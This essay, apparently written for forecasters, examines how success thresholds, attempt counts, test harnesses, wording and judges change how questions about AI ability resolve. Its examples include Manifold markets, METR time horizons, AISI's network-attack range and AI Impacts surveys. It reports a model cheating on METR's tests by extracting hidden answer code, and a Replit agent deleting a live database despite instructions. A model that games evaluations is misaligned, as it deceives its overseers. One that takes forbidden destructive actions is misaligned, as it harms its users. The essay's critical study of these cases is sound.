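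Strict rules can be unfair in the other direction. If ten prompts must each work three times in a row, a system with a 95% success rate passes only 21% of the time. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI be able to create a website via text prompt* complained about "default no" markets in which every conceivable prompt has to work several times in a row. Another replied that the price had been fairly high for a long time, so traders evidently thought the outcome was open. That is a good defence of that market, but a low price on such a question still doesn't show that the system usually fails.

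### The chess-board market

Manifold's *Will an AI image generation model successfully generate a proper chess board* required a general-purpose model to draw, by 31 July 2025, a board with every piece in its correct starting position "9 out of 10 times using a single prompt". Traders could work on the wording of the prompt, but they had to feed it directly into the model and could not edit the results. The first output each time counted as one attempt, so nobody could generate a hundred boards and submit the best one.

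Most of the arguments were about the system being tested. When a trader posted a board made with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, others objected that it had written code for a picture instead of generating one, and the creator ruled that Claude was not an image generation model. The creator then got ten perfect boards out of ten with a prompt that included an image, and asked the traders whether such a prompt should count. They objected that a model could pass by barely altering the picture it received. On 29 June the creator ruled that only text prompts were valid.

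The best result that a trader reported with text alone was three boards out of four. This is weak evidence of how the model would do on the full test. A model with a true rate of 50% would do at least that well on four boards 31% of the time. It would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine out of ten on the full test, compared with 74% for a model with a true rate of 90%. On 22 July traders put the chance of a yes at 12%.

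The rule did not limit how many batches of ten boards people could try. Suppose twenty traders each ran one batch on a model with a true success rate of 70%. Each batch would have a 15% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passed would be 96%. For a model that got half its boards right, that chance would be 19%. The criteria could have prevented this by requiring anyone claiming a yes to announce the prompt first and then run one batch in public.

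### Many attempts before a deadline

If a question resolves yes after any public success, everyone's attempts until the deadline count. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance and people make 3,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. This rule suits a feat, where one success is enough, but a question about a skill would probably resolve yes while the system still fails 999 times in 1,000.

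The number of attempts can matter even when the standard for each is demanding. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) would resolve yes if at least ten of 20 pictures of a neon sign, to be generated by its creator on 1 December, spelled "Pizza" correctly. It could also resolve yes after an earlier test, with at most one test a day from the market's opening on 16 March. A model that spelled the word correctly in a quarter of its pictures would have a 1.4% chance of passing any one test. Over 260 daily tests, it would have a 97% chance of passing at least once, assuming the pictures were independent. The market resolved no, but allowing early tests made its rule much weaker than "ten out of twenty" suggests.

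Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* requires only one win by the end of 2028, although playing chess is a skill. The grandmaster must be rated above 2,700, and the question's creator can ignore games that are not serious. The market stood at 43% in February 2026. One commenter put a 2,400-rated player's chance of winning at 4%. At that rate, a player would have an even chance of winning at least once in 17 games and a 95% chance in 74. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many serious games people will arrange, as well as how well the models will play.

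The calculation changes if the forecaster is unsure about *p*. Suppose there is an even chance that the model can't do the task at all and an even chance that it succeeds once in 500 attempts. The average of *p* is still one in a thousand, but the probability of any success in 3,000 attempts is only 50%, because in half the cases no number of attempts would succeed. Attempts by different people can fail together if they all use the same model.

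### Repeats of one prompt and new cases

Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a model handles that prompt, but little about how it would handle another. The starting position in chess, for example, is a single, very familiar picture, and a model could learn to reproduce it perfectly without being able to draw any other position. A commenter on an earlier market, Manifold's *Will AI be able to generate correct images of a chess game*, expected a mid-game position to be much harder.

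For the same reason, the formulas for pass@k and pass^k apply to one task at a time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of the values for each task, which can differ greatly from the value calculated from the average success rate. If a model always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, for which the formulas give a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. The correct value of both is 50%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Real models also succeed much more often on some tasks than on others. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had an average success rate of 66.5% on 507 business tasks and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Applying the formula to the average would give 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%.

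Repeated runs therefore provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same case. With ten images for each of five prompts and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 50 images count as about nine independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, they count as five. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same limit for groups of related test questions, where a perfectly correlated group counts as one observation.

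The 29 flawless runs that establish a 90% success rate must therefore use 29 different cases, chosen without regard to what the model does well. A question can use material that did not exist when the developer trained the model. The creator of Manifold's *Will DALL-E 4 be able to generate an image* planned to pick ten articles from the front page of the *New York Times* after the model came out and use the first ten words of each as the text for a sign. A program can also generate new cases with little effort, as in Epoch AI's (2025) chess test, which gives models positions as text. Novels take longer to produce, but a question about translating them could name a publisher in advance and use the first fifty novels it releases after forecasting closes, with one translation of each.

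## What repeated runs of AI systems show

An AI system that completes a task once may fail at it on the next attempt. Researchers have measured how often this happens by running systems repeatedly. In their results, changing the required success rate or the test set-up would often change a question's resolution from yes to no.

### Serving the same customer eight times

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench, which tests AI agents (models that can use software tools and take a series of actions) on customer service for a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow the company's written policy and update its records. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in the one correct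 state and the agent has given the customer all the information the task requires. The customer's wording varies from run to run, so repeating a task shows how well the agent handles small differences between conversations.

The best model in the 2024 experiment, GPT-4o, succeeded on about 61% of the 115 shop tasks when it tried each one once, but its pass^8, the rate of succeeding on all eight tries at a task, was below 25%. A question that required success on more than half of the tasks would have resolved yes if it counted one try at each task and no if it required all eight tries to succeed.

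In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. If every error made a correct response count as a failure, a flawless agent would have scored 52% on the full set, and no model could have met an 80% rule.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of the remaining 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web searches, files and reasoning in several steps. The models ranged from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each task, the researchers took the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculated

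outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It is also 1 if all five fail, so a question about reliability can't use consistency alone.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers' overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The study used only one agent program per benchmark, and another program might have produced a different pattern. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Opus 5, which is also newer than the models tested, still had a pass^20 well below its average success rate in Li and colleagues' business tests.

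*CAST* (2026) applies pass^k to τ-trait, a harder version of these tasks that gives the simulated customers different personalities and adds telecom and telehealth companies.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. It measures length by the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on METR's fitted curve is 50%.

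METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to length. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, which is equivalent to

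*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*H* / *t*)ᵇ

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left-hand side is the odds of success.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These give a *b* of about 0.58, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve gives rough horizons for stricter success rates, although METR has not published the last three figures below.

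| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 95% | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

A question about whether AI could do four-hour programming tasks would have resolved yes if it required a 50% success rate and no if it required 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

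The choice of bar also affects when a question resolves. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models would reach the 80% bar for tasks of a given length about 14 months after reaching the 50% bar.

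Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a question names a single two-hour task, the writer's choice of task may determine the answer.

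A model's measured horizon can also change after release, even though the model stays the same. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the answer to a question with a three-hour threshold would have changed from no to yes. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 14.5 hours in February and about 12 hours by April, after METR corrected a statistical mistake. A question that relies on METR's figures therefore needs to name the version of the measure and the date the resolver should read it.

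These estimates have wide margins of error, particularly for the strongest models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit. The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

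*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, the models would still fail at about half of such tasks.

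### Scoring a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR usually marks attempts in which a model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much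 its testers couldn’t measure it*. A question about whether the model's 50% time horizon exceeds 24 hours would resolve no under METR's usual rule and yes under either alternative.

Treating cheating as failure is the best default for a question about a skill, because someone who wants working software gains nothing when a model finds the answer key. This rule may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the tester's instructions may matter as well as the scoring rule.

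### Three attacks out of ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, a later development version of the model succeeded in six of ten, according to The Decoder.

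| Rule | April: 3 of 10 | May: 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Yes | Yes |
| At least 50% | No | Yes |
| At least 80% | No | No |

A system with a true success rate of 80% has less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding in three or fewer of ten attempts, so the April version's true rate was almost certainly below 80% under AISI's conditions. The May result is less clear, because a system with an 80% rate has a 12% chance of succeeding in six or fewer.

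The two results are also weak evidence that the model improved. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear 37% of the time. A second simulation provides further evidence of improvement. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint finished an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

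In a long task, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the model would need 96.3% reliability per step for a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% for a 60% chance. The real steps surely differ in difficulty. In April the model completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, so a question that gave credit for partial progress would have made it look much closer to success than one that counted only complete attacks.

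A one-success rule suits a question about attackers who can easily try again. It is less suitable if a failed attempt alerts the network's defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* cautions that the test environment limits what can be concluded from the three successes. A company that wanted to test its defences with a model every week would care more about the 80% rule. Either question should name the checkpoint, since both versions were called Claude Mythos Preview.

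### The same model in different set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works from.

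A question about whether an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could have resolved either way, because one result was 62.7% and another was 99.9%. The 62.7% figure is better for ranking models, since the foundation uses the standard harness for like-for-like comparisons. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to a question about the best system anyone can assemble.

Changing the test software often matters much less. METR compared its old software with its replacement, Inspect, on the same tasks. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with Inspect. On the larger set of tasks, the figures were 116 and 119 minutes, a negligible difference. A forecaster can't assume either that new test software will raise a score or that it won't.

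The conditions can also include how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning first. The tasks differ from METR's, so comparing that range with a working week doesn't cleanly measure how much written reasoning adds. The estimate is still striking because the same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that such horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

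Leaving information out of a system's instructions can greatly lower its success rate. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. Removing the shop's policy lowered its rate on the shop tasks by only about four percentage points, probably because the shop's rules were closer to common sense.

Rewording a task can affect how well a model does, even when the new wording keeps all the information. Rabanser and colleagues produced five versions of each task with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users write. Most of the leading models coped well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks allow only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas in GAIA's open-ended web searches it can send the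 agent in the wrong direction from the start. The models handled technical faults much better, and most recovered when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail.

Averaging results over several wordings of a prompt gives a better idea of what ordinary users would experience than testing one. If the question is about the best the model can do, the tester should look for the most effective prompt instead.

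### Why a failed test proves less than a success

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses an agent program and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the real test on separate tasks, so that the set-up isn't tuned to the questions it will score. Afterwards it checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's results for The Last Ones also account for token use, and a chart in The Decoder shows the average number of steps completed at each level.

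If the elicitation is poor, a capable model can fail. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability. If it does, the tester's set-up will bring it out 60% of the time. If it doesn't, the model will still pass 2% of the time, through luck or a flaw in the test. The probability that the model has the ability is then

after a pass: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) = 97%

after a failure: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.49) = 29%

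A pass makes it almost certain that the model has the ability, but a failure still leaves nearly a one-in-three chance that it does. If better elicitation brought out the ability 95% of the time, a failure would lower that chance to 5%.

A pass is strong evidence of an ability only if false passes are rare. If a model without the ability could pass 30% of the time by cheating, a pass would raise the probability that the model has the ability to only 67%. A resolver who sees a surprising success should therefore check how the model achieved it.

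The calculation concerns whether the model has the ability under any reasonable set-up. If a question specifies the prompt, tools and budget, a failure under those conditions counts directly against a yes. This makes a narrow question easier to settle, but a no gives less information about what the model could do with a better prompt or a larger budget.

### What repetition in a laboratory can't show

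Repeated runs measure a system's success rate more precisely, but the tasks still differ from real work just as much. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will replace workers. He quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR accepts much of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

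Automatic scoring may miss faults that a colleague would notice. Many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, would not be merged into the main version of the software, according to the title of a March note linked in a METR progress report (2026). METR's November update added some tasks that need human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Running the models many more times on automatically scored tasks would not have revealed this weakness.

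A success rate also gives every failure the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. One failure of that kind could outweigh the benefits of hundreds of successful runs. They also point out that programming assistants became popular despite their errors because people review the code before using it. An agent with a 90% success rate may therefore be useful to a programmer but unacceptable for issuing refunds without human review.

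Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam says that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. This is more direct evidence about work at OpenAI than a benchmark can provide, but unlike in laboratory tests, employees choose which jobs to give the models, and they may hand over harder ones as the models improve. The measured success rate could then stay flat even while the models got better at every kind of job. To separate changes in the models from changes in the jobs they are given, a forecasting question about real work would need to fix the kind of job in advance and count every job of that kind, including those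 employees do themselves.

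## Surveys that show how wording changes the answer

Changing the wording of a question about AI can move experts' forecasts by decades. The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, random groups of the 2,778 participants received different versions of a question. Because the groups were random, they probably had similar views about AI, so any large difference in their answers likely comes from the questions.

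Survey questions never resolve, so respondents don't have to predict how a resolver will rule, and their answers are closer to plain beliefs than market prices are. But respondents also aren't penalized for misreading the question.

### Every task and every occupation

Two of the questions were about AI surpassing people at every task or occupation. The first defined "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second defined "full automation of labor" as achieved when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each of them better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the questions are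 about capability.

The 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, while the 774 who answered the one about occupations gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The two dates should be about the same, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

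The gap appears in every edition. AI Impacts collected the latest responses in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results from 1,580 respondents.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
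| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The wording also affects how opinion seems to change between surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks hardly changed, but the date for occupations moved later by 28 years. Depending on which question they followed, a reader would have concluded that researchers' expectations were stable or that researchers had become much more pessimistic about progress. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, so that shift appears with either wording.

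People who report survey results usually have to choose a headline date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave a headline figure of 37 years until high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts acknowledged that this figure was biased because it left out the occupation question, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

### How three answers become one date

The dates in the table come from averaging respondents' forecasts, and none is the answer of a typical respondent. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. The 50% date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

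This method gives a lot of influence to people who think a milestone is very far off. Suppose 40% of respondents give full automation almost no chance this century. The other 60% would need to give it an average probability of 83% for the overall average to reach 50%. A moderate increase in the number of sceptics can therefore delay the 50% date by decades. The 2023 results fit this pattern. The gap between the two questions was ten years at a probability of 10% (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations) but 69 years at 50%.

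Other ways of summarising the answers give other dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, or 2116, twenty years before the date in the table. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. His own analysis combines the task and occupation questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining them makes sense if respondents were describing one event in two ways, but if they had two different events in mind, the combined forecast isn't about either of them.

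### Asking for a year or a probability

The surveys also varied the form of the answer while keeping the definition the same. They asked half of the respondents for the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching the milestone. They asked the other half for the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. Each person saw only one form throughout the survey.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who supplied years for given probabilities reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 2040, while those who supplied probabilities for given years reached it in 2057. A consistent forecaster should give the same curve in both cases. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when respondents supplied probabilities.

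Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups whose forecasts for an identically defined event differed by 17 years. A platform that asks for the probability of success by a fixed date may get a later forecast than one that asks for the date itself, even if the resolution criteria are the same.

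### Why occupations might take longer

Nobody has established why the occupation question gives such late dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several possible reasons in a preprint with the same title, and according to Portfolio the gap in the latest edition is still unexplained.

One possibility is that respondents read "fully automatable" as "fully automated", despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues thought this plausible after trying out the questions on people. The same mistake appears in a report on forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which describes the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the definition excludes deployment. Busy survey respondents could presumably misread the definition too.

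Another possibility is that respondents imagined physical work when they thought about occupations, but not when they thought about tasks. Some of the survey's data count against this. Before the question about full automation, respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Healthcare came third, but construction and repair work were not in the top five. Respondents may have been thinking of their own jobs, but most don't seem to have considered manual work the main obstacle.

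That earlier question may have affected the forecasts. Respondents to the occupation version first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then for the especially difficult occupation they had named, so they had a specific obstacle in mind when they reached the question about full automation. Respondents to the task version weren't asked these questions first and may have pictured a generally impressive machine without looking for exceptions. If so, the later date comes from people who had thought harder about what "every" means, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

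The questions also differed in that only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents could therefore allow for a war or a ban on research when forecasting full automation, but not when forecasting high-level machine intelligence. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought such a disruption quite likely. For example, if they gave full automation an 80% chance by 2116 in an undisrupted world, they would have to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that prevents it to bring the forecast down to 50%.

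The existing comparison changes the definition, the assumption and the preceding questions together, so it can't show how much each contributes. AI Impacts could test these explanations separately, for example by giving both groups the assumption about disruption, or by asking half of the occupation group about full automation before mentioning any jobs. It could also ask respondents afterwards whether a job that machines could do, but people still did, would count as automatable.

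Even those experiments wouldn't show which date is right, because that depends on what happens and on someone deciding when it has happened. Question writers also can't use a survey to decide whether to ask about tasks or occupations, because that depends on what they want to know.

### Narrower questions and smaller effects

For 39 narrower tasks, the surveys used another definition of ability. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, and respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. One task was superhuman play at Angry Birds. Forecasters on the question described earlier had to guess whether anyone would build such a program, but survey respondents did not. However, the definition is generous because a task can count as feasible up to a year before any system can do it.

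Wording doesn't always make a large difference. In 2023, random groups of respondents each received one of three questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question named "future AI advances" as the cause, with or without a 100-year limit, and 10% when it named human inability to control advanced AI.

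These answers are close but not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is one way that advances in AI could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route shouldn't be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. The medians may exaggerate the inconsistency, since people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, but the mean was also higher for loss of control, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

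Including examples in a question can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and might be less easily swayed.

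### Forecasting what a judge will say

Some forecasting questions avoid a disputed definition by naming someone whose opinion will decide the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the participants were experts on existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2030 at about 1%.

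That 1% is a forecast about both AI and Bostrom. Naming him makes the question easier to settle, but forecasters have to guess how high his standard is and how quickly he would announce his judgment. If the deadline is decades away, the criteria also need to name a successor.

In its April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The test was whether most panelists would agree that it existed. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

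The condition makes the 2050 median earlier than an unconditional median would be. A forecaster who shared both of the experts' median views, an 80% chance that the condition holds and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it does, would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance overall (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). Their overall forecast would reach 50% later, when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. The 2050 figure is therefore not directly comparable with AI Impacts' dates of 2042 and 2098, which also come from different people answering questions with different definitions.

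Relying on a majority of the panelists makes the answer depend less on one person's idea of AGI than relying on Bostrom does, although forecasters still have to predict who will be on the panel in 2050 and what they will think. The definition gives the panelists a common standard, but they would have to judge for themselves whether AI had met it in every occupation.

Questions about a panel's opinion are also easy to misreport. An earlier LEAP survey described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say each best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute restated the result as a predicted share of panelists after readers objected.

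The expected share of panelists who will choose a scenario can be very different from the probability that a majority will choose it. A forecaster who is certain that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose the rapid scenario should predict a share of 23%, but should give almost no chance that a majority will choose it. Another forecaster might think there is a 23% chance that all the panelists will choose it and a 77% chance that none will. That forecaster's expected share and probability of a majority are both 23%.

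The 2026 survey also asked when a model would reach an 80% success rate, as measured by METR, on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. A resolver could settle this question from METR's published results without relying on anyone's opinion of AGI, provided that METR still had enough long tasks to measure the models. But the question covers only software, and the experts' median forecast for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was about twenty years later.

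## Questions settled by one person's own tests

For many abilities, one person tries the system and decides whether it passed, without a benchmark or a panel. Private bets often work this way, as do many Manifold markets, where the creator can both run the test and rule on the result. The image bet between Scott Alexander and one of his readers is a good case because several people judged it over three years and disagreed about the same pictures.

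### Alexander's five pictures

In June 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, was bad at compositionality, or putting the parts of a scene together as the prompt describes. It might respond to a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander predicted on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a few months of research would probably fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought a fix would require something close to full human-level AI, and they agreed to bet.

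On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either could get access to, and Alexander would decide which one was best. The prompts asked for:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a factory in oils, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
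- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Under the lenient ten-image rule described earlier, Alexander needed one picture that was correct "in every particular" for each of at least three prompts. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators refused to draw people. If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

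Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output, reports that Alexander stood to win $3,000, which appears to be a mistake. Under the terms on Alexander's blog, the loser would pay $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for $100 at the end.

### A victory after three months

In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had won him the bet, although the terms set a single test date in 2025. Of the four generators he had tried, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed on none of the prompts. Google's Parti passed on two and got a third right in its eleventh image, but the limit was ten. Imagen passed on three by his count: the cat, the llama and the basketball.

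Imagen was not open to the public, and Alexander needed three months to persuade someone at Google to run his prompts. Google had announced Imagen in May, before he made the bet, and he thought it could probably have passed then. If so, a resolver with contacts at Google could have declared a win on the bet's first day, while one who had only DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion would have found no successes.

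Alexander also judged the two models by different standards, and said so. He refused to count DALL-E 2's picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral, but he accepted Imagen's picture of a robot in a little hat as a farmer because the ban on people had made the prompt harder.

Readers complained that he had been too generous. In response, Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked ten of the company's raters whether each image matched its prompt. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures, and seven accepted two others. Five accepted the best llama. The other five doubted that the globe at its rear was a bell, that the globe was attached to the llama, or that the rider was a child. None of the raters accepted any of the foxes, which had no lipstick, or thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

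The terms did not say how many viewers had to agree that a picture was correct, and the count depends on that number.

| Standard for accepting an image | Prompts passed by Imagen |
|---|---|
| All ten raters accept it | 0 |
| More than half accept it | 1 |
| At least half accept it | 2 |
| Alexander accepts it | 3 |

Alexander needed three to win. Even the most lenient of the ten raters would have given him at most two, so his own scoring was more generous than all of theirs. He had money on the result, but he also knew what each picture was meant to show, which can mislead even an honest judge.

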